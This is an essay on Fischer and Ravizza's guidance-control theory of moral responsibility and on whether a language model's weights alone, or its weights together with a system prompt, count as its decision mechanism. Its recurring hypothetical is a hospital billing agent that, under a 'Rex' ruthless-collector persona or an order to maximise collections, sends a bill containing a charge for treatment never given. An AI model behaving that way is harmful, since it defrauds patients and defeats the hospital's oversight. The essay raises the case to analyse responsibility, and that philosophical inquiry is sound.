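# What Counts as the Same Decision Mechanism When a Language Model's Prompt Changes

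## Guidance control and how a language model reaches a decision

Guidance control is the kind of control a person needs over her conduct to be morally responsible for it, according to one leading theory that the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed in the 1980s and 1990s. Being morally responsible means, roughly, being a fair target for praise and blame, or for attitudes such as gratitude and resentment. To decide whether someone had guidance control, Fischer and Ravizza ask whether the same process that actually led to her action would have led her to act differently if she had had good reason to.

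The theory of guidance control was developed with human beings in mind. The phrase "the same process" is harder to apply to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and a growing amount of software that acts without step-by-step supervision. What a model does depends on the text it receives, some of which states the facts of the case and some of which tells the model how to behave. Changing a few lines can make a careful model act like a bully, and it is far from obvious whether the same process is running before and after the change.

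### Control without alternatives

An older and more familiar view holds that a person is responsible for an action only if she could have done something else. Philosophers call this the Principle of Alternative Possibilities. Causal determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together settle everything that happens. If it is true, it seems that nobody could ever have done otherwise, and so, by this principle, that nobody is responsible for anything.

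In 1969 Harry Frankfurt argued against the principle with an example, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) gives a close version of it. Jones has decided to shoot Smith. Black also wants Smith dead, but would prefer that Jones do it on his own. Black secretly makes sure he can manipulate Jones into shooting if Jones shows any sign of backing out. Jones never wavers and shoots Smith for his own reasons, while Black does nothing.

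Jones could not have avoided shooting Smith. Yet he seems just as guilty as he would have been without Black, since Black had no part in what happened. Fischer and Ravizza tell a similar story in *The Inevitable* about a man named Sam, who shoots a mayor while a device in his brain monitors him and never intervenes. Philosophers call such stories Frankfurt cases, and they call the person who is ready to intervene the counterfactual intervener.

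One objection to Frankfurt's example is that Jones did have an alternative of a sort, because he could have shown the sign of wavering that would have prompted Black to intervene. In *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, Fischer (2006) replies by imagining an agent who has no alternatives and supposing that, for this reason, he is not responsible. If the agent is then given one alternative, an involuntary blush that would trigger an intervention, it is hard to see how that possibility could give him the control he lacked. William Rowe and R. Jay Wallace complained that Fischer had simply decreed which alternatives count. Fischer concedes that he is offering intuitive considerations more than a strict argument, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the debate over Frankfurt's example as still open. The theory of guidance control accepts Frankfurt's position.

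If Jones had no alternatives but did have control, there must be two kinds of control. Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, distinguishes them with two car journeys. In the first, he steers right in a car that works properly, and he could have steered left. In the second, he also steers right, but the steering has a hidden fault that would have sent the car right even if he had tried to turn another way. He never tries, so the fault has no effect. He guides the car in the same way both times, rather than merely causing its movement, as he would if he had sneezed and jerked the wheel. This is guidance control. Regulative control is the power to make the car go somewhere else, which he has only on the first journey. Fischer claims that responsibility requires guidance control but not regulative control.

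### Why the test concerns a mechanism

If guiding an action does not consist in having options, the natural view is that it consists in being responsive to reasons. On this view, a person acts freely when she would have acted differently had there been good reason to. A compulsive hand-washer does not act freely, because he would go on washing whatever anyone told him.

Stated that way, the answer conflicts with Frankfurt cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Frank Zappa playing the banjo in his studio. If Jimi Hendrix walked in and asked him to switch to guitar, Zappa would happily switch. The example then adds a demon who wants banjo music and will manipulate Zappa if he makes any move to stop. With the demon there, Zappa would keep playing the banjo even if Hendrix begged him to switch. Zappa the person no longer responds to Hendrix's request, although the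 demon has not intervened and nothing about how Zappa came to play has changed.

Fischer avoids this problem by testing the mechanism that produced the action rather than the whole person. He says he means by "mechanism" only the "way" the action came about. Zappa's playing came about through his ordinary deliberation about what to play, and manipulation by a demon would be a different mechanism. The tester therefore leaves the demon out, keeps Zappa's ordinary deliberation in place, and lets Hendrix make his request. Zappa picks up the guitar, which shows that the deliberation behind the banjo playing was responsive.

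Fischer explains that the other scenarios describe dispositions of the actual sequence of events, not options that were open to the agent. This is why the tester may remove the very thing that took away Zappa's alternatives, even though doing so can look like cheating. Similarly, a wine glass is fragile even in a padded box where nothing can break it. We can ask what would happen if it fell on stone without suggesting that it could have got out of the box.

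Not everyone on Fischer's side of the debate thinks mechanisms are necessary. The encyclopedia reports that Carolina Sartorio, in a 2016 book, explains Zappa's responsibility by the actual causes of his playing alone, and counts the absence of a request from Hendrix as one of those causes. Her proposal would avoid much of the difficulty of saying what a mechanism is, but Fischer and Ravizza's account depends on that notion.

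### Recognising a reason and acting on it

An agent has guidance control of an action when the mechanism that produces it is the agent's own and is moderately responsive to reasons. A person makes a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for acting from mechanisms of that kind. This ownership condition excludes cases such as secret mind control, where somebody else has installed the responsiveness. Most of the theory's detail is in the responsiveness condition.

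Responding to a reason takes receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, and reactivity, the capacity to act on the reasons one has recognised. *Moral Responsibility for Actions* (Fischer and Ravizza, 1998) sets a higher standard for receptivity than for reactivity. If responsibility required an agent to act on every sufficient reason, weak-willed people who clearly see what they ought to do would escape blame. If a single success were enough for both capacities, agents with a bizarre grasp of reasons would count as responsible. Fischer and Ravizza's intermediate standard, moderate responsiveness, is meant to avoid both results.

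*A Problem for Guidance Control* (Todd and Tognazzini, 2008) sets out the definitions clause by clause, and some notation makes them easier to follow. Let M be the kind of mechanism that actually operated, and let W(M) be the set of possible scenarios in which M operates and the agent has sufficient reason to do something other than what she actually did.

- M is regularly receptive if there are scenarios in W(M) where the agent recognises the sufficient reason, and those scenarios form an understandable pattern.
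- M is weakly reactive if there is at least one scenario in W(M) where the agent recognises the sufficient reason and does otherwise for that reason.
- M is moderately responsive if it is both, and if some of the reasons to which it is receptive are moral ones.

The demand for a pattern is meant to handle cases like this one, which Todd and Tognazzini use. You buy a concert ticket for $50. If it had cost $5 million, you would have seen the price as a sufficient reason not to buy it, but at $6 million you would have seen no such reason. Without an explanation for this difference, your recognition of the reason at $5 million starts to look accidental, and you lack the grasp of reasons that responsibility requires.

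Fischer and Ravizza require reactivity in only a single scenario because they hold that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that an agent who can act on one reason to do otherwise can act on any. Many commentators find this hard to believe. Fischer has since said that he could give up the claim if necessary without losing his main conclusions.

Put together, the definitions amount to a procedure:

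1. Find the mechanism that actually produced the action, and fix its kind.
2. Vary the reasons. Consider scenarios in which that kind of mechanism operates and there is sufficient reason to act differently, leaving out any intervener who played no part in what happened.
3. Observe, in each scenario, whether the agent recognises the reason and whether she acts on it.
4. Check that the successes in recognition make sense as a pattern, that they include moral reasons, and that the agent acts on a recognised reason at least once.

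A mechanism can pass all four steps even if the agent cannot recognise the reason against the particular action. Todd and Tognazzini imagine Tony, who slaps you to amuse his friends. Tony recognises that other people's pain is a reason not to slap them, and he sometimes refrains because of it. Inexplicably, he cannot see your pain as such a reason. If his pattern of recognition counts as understandable, the theory implies that he is responsible for slapping you, although he could not see what was wrong with it. If it does not count, the theory implies that he is also not responsible for slapping Jessica, whose pain he does recognise as a reason. Both verdicts seem wrong. One repair they consider is to require that the agent be able to recognise the actual reason against the action, as well as reasons in general.

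That seems the right repair. "Tony cannot recognise your pain as a reason" means that he does not recognise it in any scenario where his actual kind of mechanism operates. So even a claim about what an agent is unable to recognise depends on first deciding which scenarios contain the same mechanism, and Fischer relies on intuitions about clear cases to decide that.

### From text to action

To apply this to a language model, we need to know how the model gets from input text to an action. A model consists of a fixed program and a very large collection of numbers, called weights and written θ (theta). Training sets the weights, and ordinary use does not change them, so thousands of simultaneous conversations with a given model all run on the same θ.

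The context, c, differs between conversations. It is all the text on which the model conditions its next output. When a company deploys a model, the context usually begins with a system prompt, which contains the company's standing instructions. The rest of the context is the conversation so far and the results of any tools the model has used, such as a database search.

Given a context, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The surrounding software picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again. The probability of a whole output y, made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, is therefore a product:

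P_θ(y | c) = P_θ(y₁ | c) × P_θ(y₂ | c, y₁) × P_θ(y₃ | c, y₁, y₂) × …

Picking the token is called sampling. A setting named temperature controls how adventurous it is: at high temperatures unlikely tokens come up more often, and at zero the software always takes the most probable one. Porter (2024), in *Moral Agency in Silico*, set the temperature to zero in a study of language models facing moral dilemmas, so that the model and the prompt would fix the answer completely. (In practice, small differences in how the hardware rounds its arithmetic can still make two runs diverge.)

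For a system like this, an action is an output with consequences. Some outputs are messages that a person reads. Others are commands, such as to send an email or update an account, in a format the surrounding software recognizes. The software carries out the command and adds the result to the context. An omission is an output that leaves something out. Fischer extends his account from actions to omissions, so it can cover these outputs too.

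Developers first adjust the weights so that the model predicts the next token across a very large body of text by many kinds of writers. The model can then continue a legal brief or a villain's monologue about equally well. In the next stage, post-training, developers adjust the weights further, using example conversations and ratings of the model's answers. Afterwards, the outputs have a default character, usually a polite and helpful assistant who avoids causing harm. That character is a strong tendency in θ, but the context can counteract it.

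On Fischer's theory, the randomness in sampling should matter very little to a question about control. He designed the theory so that whether someone is a responsible agent would not depend on whether the laws of nature work with probabilities of 100 per cent or 99, and a temperature setting should make as little difference.

Randomness complicates the measurement. At temperatures above zero, many outputs have some small probability, so a model run often enough may object to a bill whatever the bill contains. One chance objection would not make the mechanism weakly reactive, because the definition requires that the agent do otherwise *for that reason*. A tester should instead check whether objections are more probable when the bill contains something to object to.

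### The billing agent

Imagine a hospital that uses a language model to prepare patients' bills and pursue payment. The model has tools for looking up the itemised charges and the treatment record. On one account it finds a charge for a treatment that, the record shows, nobody ever gave. It can flag the charge for a member of staff, or it can send the bill and say nothing. That the patient never had the treatment is a sufficient reason to flag the charge, and a moral one. The hospital runs the same weights, with the same account and the same record, under three different system prompts:

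- **A** describes an ordinary assistant who prepares bills and helps with questions about them.
- **B** instructs the model to maximise collections and not to question charges.
- **C** gives the model a persona, a character for its outputs to express: Rex, a ruthless collector.

Under any one of these prompts, the test is easy to run. A tester can change one line of the treatment record so that the treatment did take place, run the billing agent again, a thousand times if she likes, and see whether the flag disappears. Philosophers have to imagine such scenarios for people, because nobody can take Jones back to the morning of the shooting and give him a better reason to stay at home.

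Suppose the agent says nothing under C. This might be a failure of receptivity, where nothing in the process registered the mismatch between the charge and the record as a reason to stop. Or it might be a failure of reactivity, where the model's working notes mention the mismatch but the bill goes out anyway. As in the case of Tony, Rex might respond sensibly to many reasons but fail to recognize this one. Rex might, for example, drop a claim as soon as the record showed that the patient had already paid.

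Philosophers dispute whether an AI system can be a moral agent at all, so talk of responsibility may seem premature. Carissa Véliz, one of the sceptics Semler (2025) lists in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, holds that algorithms lack both autonomy and responsiveness to reasons because they do not feel anything. Semler disagrees, arguing that an entity without consciousness could still act, possess moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and have moral understanding, though she does not claim that existing systems possess concepts.

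Porter goes further and concludes that current language models already show features of moral agency, since they adjusted their choices when personal relationships and social pressure were added to a dilemma. This evidence is weak because Porter's hypothesis would have failed only if the model's decisions had stayed the same under such changes. A model that changes its decisions in response to irrelevant wording would pass that test as easily as one that responds to reasons.

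The question about the billing agent matters whether or not models can be moral agents. If they can, blame for the silence under C depends on what the mechanism there could respond to. If they can't, the hospital still has to decide whether good behaviour in a trial under A is a reason to trust the system under C, and that depends on the same thing.

Frankfurt cases offer only limited help with it. Suppose the hospital had installed a filter to delete any flag before the staff saw it, and the model never produced one. The filter would play the part of Black, and a tester could justifiably leave it out because it did nothing. The Rex prompt can't be left out for that reason, because it was in the context and influenced every token of the output. But the treatment record was in the same context and influenced the same tokens, and the purpose of the test is to vary the record.

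Fischer and Ravizza divide what leads to an action into a mechanism and the reasons that bear on it. The expression P_θ(y | c) divides it into weights θ and context c. These two divisions may not match, and they are most likely to differ on where the system prompt belongs. If the agent flags the charge under A and stays silent under C, does its conduct under A show anything about the mechanism that acted under C?

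## What Fischer and Ravizza mean by the same mechanism

A tester who compares what the billing agent did under one prompt with what it would do under another has to know when two runs use the same mechanism. Fischer and Ravizza answer this only partly, even for human beings. They require the mechanism in the imagined scenario to be of the same kind as the one that actually operated, but they mostly rely on intuition to say what the kinds are.

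Fischer and Ravizza require only sameness of kind, because no two episodes of deliberation involve the same firings of the same neurons. Fischer (2021), in *Zdolność reagowania na racje a odpowiedzialność moralna*, the Polish translation of a 1987 paper that sketches the theory, says that two processes can be of one kind without matching in every small detail. So the scenarios a tester considers may differ from what happened both in the agent's incentives and in small details of the process.

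### Choosing one kind out of many

Suppose Fischer deliberates in the ordinary way and then gives five per cent of his salary to United Way, a charity. He should clearly count as responsible for the gift. But one true description of the process behind it is "deliberation that precedes giving five per cent of one's salary to United Way". In every possible scenario with deliberation of that kind, he gives the money, however strong his reasons not to. If this were the relevant kind of mechanism, it would be unresponsive to reasons, and he would not be responsible.

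To rule out such descriptions, Fischer counts a mechanism M that leads to an act X as relevant to responsibility for X only if the operation of M does not entail that X occurs. He calls a mechanism that meets this condition temporally intrinsic. The condition also helps with the billing agent. If someone describes the mechanism under prompt C as "Rex letting a false charge through", the description already entails that the mechanism never flags the charge.

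Many descriptions meet the condition, and Fischer says he has no general theory for choosing among them. He presupposes that each act has one intuitively natural mechanism that is the right one for judging responsibility. In 1987 he did not think presupposing this was a problem.

Fischer gives the example of Jim, who has a literally irresistible urge to take a drug and takes it. "Deliberation involving an irresistible urge to take the drug" fails the condition that a mechanism's operation must not already include the action. "Deliberation involving an irresistible urge" meets the condition, but it would wrongly make Jim responsible. In some scenario he has an irresistible urge to *refrain*, and he refrains, so Fischer counts this kind of mechanism as responsive to reasons. Fischer concludes that neither description picks out the relevant mechanism, if the theory is to agree with our intuitive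 judgments. He settles on a physical process in Jim's central nervous system, of the kind that occurs in people with irresistible urges, and this process does not respond to reasons.

That seems the right verdict on Jim, but the theory ought to explain why he isn't responsible, and Fischer relied on the judgment that he isn't when choosing the mechanism. Fischer described the mechanism behind the charitable gift in everyday psychological terms, but switched to physical terms for the drug-taking because the psychological ones gave the wrong answer.

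Fischer offers a second formulation for readers who dislike the presupposition. Under it, an agent is responsible if every temporally intrinsic mechanism that actually led to the act was responsive, so nobody has to choose the right mechanism.

This is much harder to satisfy than it looks. One candidate is the process in your brain up to the moment before you act, described in full physical detail. Fischer considers only scenarios with the actual laws of nature, and if determinism is true, those laws will lead from that process to the same act every time, barring outside interference. There will therefore always be an unresponsive candidate, and nobody will be responsible for anything, which is the result the theory is meant to avoid. Fischer could reply that the full physical description, together with the laws, entails the act and so fails his condition. But the same seems to be true of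 the physical process behind Jim's urge, which Fischer needs to meet it.

### The reply to Bratman

After the book came out in 1998, the philosopher Michael Bratman asked how Fischer and Ravizza individuate mechanisms, meaning how they decide where one kind ends and another begins. His example was their case of Judith, a peaceful woman in whom scientists secretly implant a strong desire to be violent. Fischer and Ravizza want to say that a "manipulation mechanism" produced her violence. Bratman pointed out that this phrase could not refer to the way the desire actually motivated her, or to the earlier history of its implantation.

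Neither will do. An implanted desire may move Judith exactly as one of her own would, so its workings don't set it apart. The scientists had finished their operation before she acted, so it would be odd to call it the mechanism that was running when she did.

Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, call this a difficult but fair question and concede, "We do not have a well worked-out theory of mechanism individuation." Instead, they try to divide mechanisms consistently, in ways that strike them as intuitive and natural. They invite readers to check their consistency and to judge the whole theory by how well it handles hard cases. They add that an agent need not know everything about where the inputs to a mechanism came from or how the mechanism works inside.

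Fischer and Ravizza do hold that ordinary practical reasoning differs in kind from reasoning in which someone has implanted crucial inputs by direct manipulation or is manipulating the processing electronically. They find this "tolerably clear", and their treatment of Frankfurt cases depends on it. If Jones's ordinary reasoning and Black's manipulation were one kind of mechanism, someone testing Jones's mechanism could not justify leaving Black out.

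Requiring consistency stops a defender of the theory from redrawing the boundaries between mechanisms whenever a case counts against the theory, but it can't show that the boundaries are in the right place. One person might count reasoning under a severe phobia as ordinary practical reasoning, while another counts it as a separate kind, and each could do so consistently.

The two works also treat manipulation differently. In the 1987 paper, an intervention undermines responsibility when it leaves the agent with an unresponsive process. A scientist can manipulate a single cell at the edge of someone's brain without doing this, and Fischer says that even hypnosis and brainwashing excuse a person only if the process they produce cannot respond to reasons. By 2000, Fischer and Ravizza count Judith's implanted mechanism as different in kind from her ordinary reasoning even though it is moderately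 responsive, partly because of where its inputs come from.

Much therefore depends on what "crucial" means. Fischer and Ravizza don't say where, between changing a single cell and implanting a violent new desire, an intervention turns a person's ordinary reasoning into something else. The line is even harder to find for a language model, because someone else (or other software) inserts the treatment record into the context, just as someone else inserts the system prompt.

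### Fred and the fire

Fischer and Ravizza rely most on the notion of a kind of mechanism when they claim that reactivity is "all of a piece". *Remixed Responsibility* (Taylor 2016) explains the claim with their example of Brown, who is very fond of a non-addictive drug called Plezu. Brown would refuse to take Plezu if it cost $1,000. He sees that a price of $2,000 would also be a sufficient reason to refuse, but he takes the drug at that price anyway. On Fischer and Ravizza's view, he is responsible for taking it because his mechanism would have reacted to a price of $1,000, which shows that it could have reacted to $2,000.

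The reasoning behind this has four steps:

1. In some scenario a mechanism of kind M operates, and the agent acts on a sufficient reason to do otherwise.
2. Mechanisms of kind M therefore have the power to turn a recognised reason into action.
3. The mechanism that actually operated was of kind M.
4. It therefore had the power to react to the actual reason, although it did not.

The second step follows from the first only if the power comes from the mechanism and not from something else in the scenario. If a tow truck pulls a car up a steep hill, we learn nothing about whether cars of that kind can climb it on their own.

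Alfred Mele's example of Fred tests this reasoning. Fred's agoraphobia is so severe that he has not left his house in ten years, whatever his family say or offer him, and he misses his daughter's wedding. But Fred is even more afraid of raging fires than of going out. If his house had caught fire on the day of the wedding, he would have left and gone to the wedding. He therefore reacts to a reason to leave in one possible scenario, which is all that weak reactivity requires. Mele thinks it is wrong to hold Fred responsible on this basis for staying at home, because he is not responsible for having the phobia and it takes something as frightening as a fire to get him out.

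Fischer and Ravizza accept that Fred is responsible and try to make this conclusion more plausible. They distinguish being responsible from deserving blame, since people can also be responsible for morally neutral acts, and they would not be inclined to blame Fred. They also want to distinguish Fred, whose urges are very strong, from somebody whose urges are irresistible or whose brain a manipulator controls. They believe that a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any such reason, so they say that Fred's mechanism could have responded even to the reason he actually had, the wedding.

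The fire is weak evidence for this conclusion. It gives Fred a reason to leave, but it may also cause a terror that overwhelms the process that normally keeps him indoors. If so, his escape would not show whether his everyday reasoning could have got him to a wedding.

Fischer had considered a reply of this type in 1987, when Ferdinand Schoeman put a different case to him. A madman kills passengers on the Staten Island ferry with a sabre, and only knowing that it was Friday would have stopped him. He seems far too irrational to be responsible, yet he responds to one reason. Fischer saw two possible replies. He could say that a different mechanism would have operated if the madman had known it was Friday, or he could restrict the reasons that count. The later demand for an understandable pattern of recognition develops the second idea. It doesn't help with Fred, who may understand what reasons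 he has to go out. The first idea would help only if the fire brings in a different kind of mechanism, and whether it does depends on how we describe the mechanism that kept him indoors.

| Kind of mechanism that kept Fred at home | Does it also operate in the fire? | Is Fred reactive? |
|---|---|---|
| Practical reasoning | Yes | Yes |
| Practical reasoning under a dread of going out | Yes, if he still dreads it as he runs | Yes |
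| Practical reasoning in which the dread of going out is the strongest fear at work | No, because he fears the fire more | No |
| The exact process in his brain that day | No | No |

The third description is temporally intrinsic, since people sometimes act against their strongest fear. It is also a fairly natural way to describe an agoraphobic. So Fischer's condition is compatible with both verdicts on Fred, and our intuitions about what is natural don't obviously favour either.

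Fischer returned to Fred in 2006 and was less sure of the all-of-a-piece claim, which he calls "not entirely uncontentious". He says that an agent who can react to any reason may still find it very difficult to react in a particular context. He is open to a stricter reactivity condition that uses what he calls spheres of responsiveness. A reaction to an ordinary incentive would fall in an inner sphere, while one that requires a raging fire would fall in an outer sphere and might not be enough for responsibility. He grants that the borders between spheres would be hard to draw.

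Using the spheres would probably lead to a better verdict on Fred, but it wouldn't settle what counts as his mechanism. To find out how small an incentive would have moved him, a tester still has to know which of the milder scenarios contain the same mechanism.

### The generality problem

Fred's case is one instance of a difficulty that philosophers know as the generality problem. As an argument against the theory it goes like this:

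1. Any process that leads to an act belongs to many kinds at once, some broad and some narrow.
2. To find out whether the process was responsive, we look at other scenarios in which a process of the same kind operates.
3. Different kinds bring in different scenarios, and some of these differences change the verdict.
4. The theory contains no rule that picks one kind for each act.
5. So the theory alone does not tell us whether an agent had guidance control.

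The first two premises are hard to deny, Fred's case supports the third, and Fischer and Ravizza concede the fourth. They could accept the conclusion, since a theory of responsibility may leave some questions to good judgment, and Fischer remarks that the phenomena are "messy around the edges". But very narrow and very broad descriptions show that the choice of kind can change the verdict in easy cases as well as marginal ones.

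The narrowest description of a mechanism specifies the process that led to the act, μ, down to its smallest physical properties. Let W(μ) be the set of scenarios in which μ operates and the agent has sufficient reason to do otherwise. Any process in which she takes in that reason will leave some trace in her brain that μ lacks, so she doesn't recognise the reason through μ in any scenario in W(μ). The world around her can change while μ stays the same, but only in ways she doesn't notice. On this description, no mechanism is ever receptive to reasons, and nobody has guidance control of anything.

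For the billing agent, the narrowest description of what produced its silence is the weights θ running on the exact context c. Changing one line of the treatment record changes c, so if that description defines the mechanism, the tester can't vary the record without replacing the mechanism, and the test can't be run.

Describing the mechanism very broadly causes the opposite problem. Fischer gives the example of a man whom a hypnotist has primed to hit whoever is nearby when the telephone rings. Nobody thinks the man is responsible for the punch. But if the mechanism is "a human being making a decision", it also operates in scenarios without a hypnotist, and in many of those the man sees good reason not to hit anyone and doesn't. The test would then attribute to him a capacity that played no part in the punch.

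Max, another of Fischer's examples, drinks himself nearly unconscious at a party, drives home and hits a child. Fischer thinks the process that led to the accident probably could not respond to reasons. He still holds Max responsible, because Max had earlier chosen to get drunk, acting from a mechanism that was responsive, and should have known what might follow. If the mechanism were simply "Max's way of controlling a car", Fischer would not need to look back to that choice. Sober Max brakes for children, so the test would treat drunk Max as able to do the same.

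So the right description must be broad enough for the reasons to vary and narrow enough to exclude capacities that were not at work. Many descriptions meet both conditions, including all but the last of those given for Fred's mechanism.

### The same problem about knowledge

Fischer modelled his account partly on Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, and the comparison shows how he handles kinds of mechanism in practice. Roughly, Nozick holds that you know something if your belief tracks the truth, meaning that you would not have held the belief if it had been false. In one of his examples, a grandmother sees that her grandson is well when he visits, so surely she knows he is well. But if he had been ill or dead, the family would have told her he was fine to spare her feelings, and she would have believed them, so her belief doesn't seem to track the truth.

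Fischer treats this as the counterpart of a Frankfurt case. The relatives, like Black, are ready to step in but play no part. We set them aside by holding fixed how she actually formed her belief, which was by looking.

Another of Nozick's examples is harder. When his philosophy class is cancelled, a student usually goes back to his room and takes hallucinogens, and sometimes he then hallucinates that he is in the class. Today he really is in the class. Nozick says the student doesn't know this, because he might have believed it even if he weren't there. A classmate who sees and hears much the same things but never takes hallucinogens does know.

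To get this result, Fischer takes the first student's method to be introspection, which he counts as the same method with or without the drug. But he treats action differently. He compares a scenario in which he rescues a drowning swimmer after ordinary deliberation with one in which somebody injects him with a drug that gives him an irresistible desire to do so, and he says that a different mechanism operates in the second. He attributes this difference between belief and action to our natural tendency to divide mechanisms more finely when we think about action.

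We may well have that tendency, but it needs a justification. If we divided methods of forming beliefs just as finely, introspection on hallucinogens would be a different method from sober introspection, and the student would know he was in class after all. As with Jim, we seem to be choosing the kind that gives the verdict we want.

Fischer points out another difference between the two theories, which makes the generality problem worse for his own. For knowledge, only the closest scenarios in which the belief is false matter, so defining the kind of mechanism broadly does limited damage. For reactivity, one scenario is enough, however remote, provided the laws of nature are the actual ones and the same kind of mechanism operates. Because the scenario doesn't have to be close, Fischer's theory has to rely mostly on the choice of kind to exclude irrelevant scenarios.

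Reliabilism, roughly the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, has a similar problem. A process is reliable if processes of its kind usually lead to true beliefs, but a glance out of a car window might count as seeing, seeing at dusk, or seeing a distant barn at dusk from a moving car, and these kinds will have different success rates. Fischer knew that the idea of "the same mechanism" had caused trouble in the theory of knowledge, and he expected similar trouble in the theory of action. He said that a fuller defence of his view would need a closer account of that idea.

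### Moving to a higher level of description

A defender of the theory might answer that the narrow descriptions were never serious candidates, because responsiveness to reasons is a high-level property. A calculator sends different currents through its circuits when it adds 2 and 3 than when it adds 2 and 2, but it follows the same addition procedure. Similarly, a person's deliberation could be the same kind of process on two occasions even though its physical details, and the reasons fed into it, are different. Fischer's remark that sameness of kind doesn't require sameness in every small detail lends some support to this answer.

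This seems a good answer to the narrow version of the problem. We can ask how a procedure would handle a different input only if the input is not part of the procedure. If we hold every physical detail fixed, we are no longer testing for responsiveness. To test the billing agent, we have to be able to vary the treatment record, so the mechanism can't include the whole context.

But the answer leaves open which high-level description to use. "Practical reasoning" and "practical reasoning in which the dread of going out is the strongest fear at work" are both psychological descriptions, and they lead to opposite verdicts on Fred. Fischer also can't say that the right level is always the psychological one without giving up his treatment of Jim. He could perhaps describe Jim's craving psychologically, by its strength, but he would then need to explain why the description of Jim's mechanism should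 include the strength of his craving when the description of Fred's leaves out the strength of his dread.

The test also risks circularity, because if we choose the level at which the agent appears responsive, she will pass the test. We can separate a calculator's procedure from its input independently, since its designers decided which was which, but we have no such design for Fred. Carl Ginet suggested dropping mechanisms and asking about the agent as he actually was, but Fischer suspects that the same difficulty would return. Other philosophers have tried to supply standards for mechanisms. McKenna (2005), in *Reasons Reactivity and Incompatibilist Intuitions*, looks to the way morally competent people interpret one another's conduct, and *Moral Responsibility and Motivational Mechanisms* (2012) gives a common-sense account of the relevant kinds.

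Fischer and Ravizza have some reason to rely on intuition about people, because we have a long shared practice of telling deliberation from habit, craving or hypnosis, and we agree about many of the cases. We have no comparable practice for language models. When a billing agent runs under the Rex prompt, we have no clear intuition about whether it is reasoning in its ordinary way on an unusual instruction or whether a different kind of process has taken over.

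The method of consistency still has some use there, because it requires the hospital to decide whether the system prompt is part of the mechanism and keep to that decision. If the prompt is part of the mechanism, the hospital can't offer good conduct under prompt A as evidence about the mechanism that ran under C. If the prompt is only an input, the hospital can't attribute the silence under C to a different mechanism.

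## Weights alone, or weights with a system prompt, as the mechanism

A person's way of handling a case usually comes from a different source than the facts of the case. A billing clerk reads the facts in a record, but her patience and scruples come from years of upbringing and practice. A language model receives both as text, so the c in P_θ(y | c) includes both the treatment record and the Rex prompt.

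Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, says it is not clear how to identify the mechanisms that produce an AI system's actions, and he turns to a purely behavioural test instead. But two simple answers are worth trying before we give up on mechanisms. The mechanism might be the weights alone, or the weights together with the system prompt.

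### Reason changes and setting changes

Comparing the two answers requires distinguishing two kinds of edits to the context. A reason change alters the facts that bear on what should be done. A setting change alters how the model is instructed or described but leaves those facts unchanged. Here are some edits a tester could make to the billing example.

| Edit | Where the text sits | Kind of change |
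|---|---|---|
| The record now shows that the patient had the treatment | Tool result | Reason |
| The false charge rises from $40 to $4,000 | Tool result | Reason |
| "Prepare accurate bills" becomes "maximise collections" | System prompt | Mostly setting |
| The helpful assistant becomes Rex | System prompt | Setting |
| "A nurse checks every bill before it goes out" | System prompt | Reason |
| "From now on, be as tough as you can" | User's message | Mostly setting |
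| "Your employer forbids questioning charges" | System prompt | Both |

We can't classify a sentence by whether it appears in the system prompt or the user's message. Companies often put facts in system prompts, such as opening hours and refund rules, and users often give instructions about tone and character. To classify an edit, we have to ask whether it would change what a decent and well-informed clerk ought to do, or how strong her reasons are. This is partly a moral judgment, so we can't make it from the wording alone.

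The line about the employer is hard to interpret because it gives the model both a fact and an instruction. The fact would matter to any clerk, who might lose her job for speaking up or might infer that another department handles disputes. If the billing agent goes silent after a tester adds this line, it may be treating the fact as a reason to stay silent, or just following the instruction.

The tester can separate these to some extent. She can add a fact with no command ("a separate team reviews every disputed charge"), or a command that conveys as little fact as possible ("do not question charges"). But the separation can't be complete, because an order from someone entitled to give it is itself a reason to comply. Prompt B is mixed for this reason. The Rex prompt comes closer to a pure setting change, because being called Rex doesn't give a clerk better grounds for sending a false bill.

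### The weights as the mechanism

The case for the weights-only view is short:

1. The test holds the mechanism fixed while the reasons vary, so the mechanism must be something that persists from one scenario to the next.
2. The weights θ persist through every conversation with a given model, and the text does not.
3. A system prompt is text, which the model processes with the same weights as it does the treatment record.
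4. So the mechanism is θ at work, and everything in the context is input to it.

Treating the weights alone as the mechanism makes sameness easy to check. Anyone with access to two copies of a model can compare the files, and nobody has to sort the prompt's sentences into reasons and settings first.

The second premise is weaker than it looks, though, because the hospital's system prompt also stays the same across every bill the hospital sends. The weights stay the same across more cases than the prompt does only if we include the other companies that use the model, and we would need a reason to include them when judging one bill.

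Treating the weights θ alone as the mechanism creates a problem when we run the test. Under prompt C, the agent lets the false charge through. The tester then swaps in prompt A, and the agent flags the charge because the patient never had the treatment. If the mechanism is θ, the same mechanism operates in both cases, and under A the agent recognises the sufficient reason and acts on it. Weak reactivity requires only one such scenario, so the agent under C counts as weakly reactive because of what it does under A.

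A pretrained model can continue almost any kind of text, so for nearly any reason there will be some context in which a capable model acts on it. Weak reactivity would then be very easy to satisfy. Receptivity might be harder to satisfy, because W(M) would also include contexts in which the model plays someone too dim or too cruel to see the point of any rule, and those contexts could disrupt the pattern of recognition even for the agent under A. In both cases, the test combines the conduct of every agent that anyone could build on these weights.

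The Rex prompt shaped the bill, whereas the padding around a wine glass does nothing to the glass unless someone drops it. This difference weakens a possible defense, that the prompt merely keeps θ's responsiveness from showing, as padding does with a glass's fragility.

A better defence would compare the model to a person under orders. If a manager tells a clerk to keep quiet and she does, we may still blame her, partly because she would have spoken up without the order. This seems right when the clerk saw what was wrong and set her own judgment aside. The model under C may do something similar, or it may never detect the mismatch between charge and record. These cases are very different, but the agent passes in both on the weights-only view.

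### The configuration as the mechanism

The obvious repair is to include the prompt. Split the context into the system prompt s and the rest r, so that c = (s, r). On the configuration view, the mechanism is the process that takes r to an output with both θ and s held fixed:

r → P_θ(y | s, r)

The tester varies the record, the size of the charge and what the patient writes, but keeps the standing instructions fixed. Good conduct under A is then no longer evidence that the agent behaves well under C. A sensible hospital would also test a product this way before using it, because it will run the whole configuration, not just the weights.

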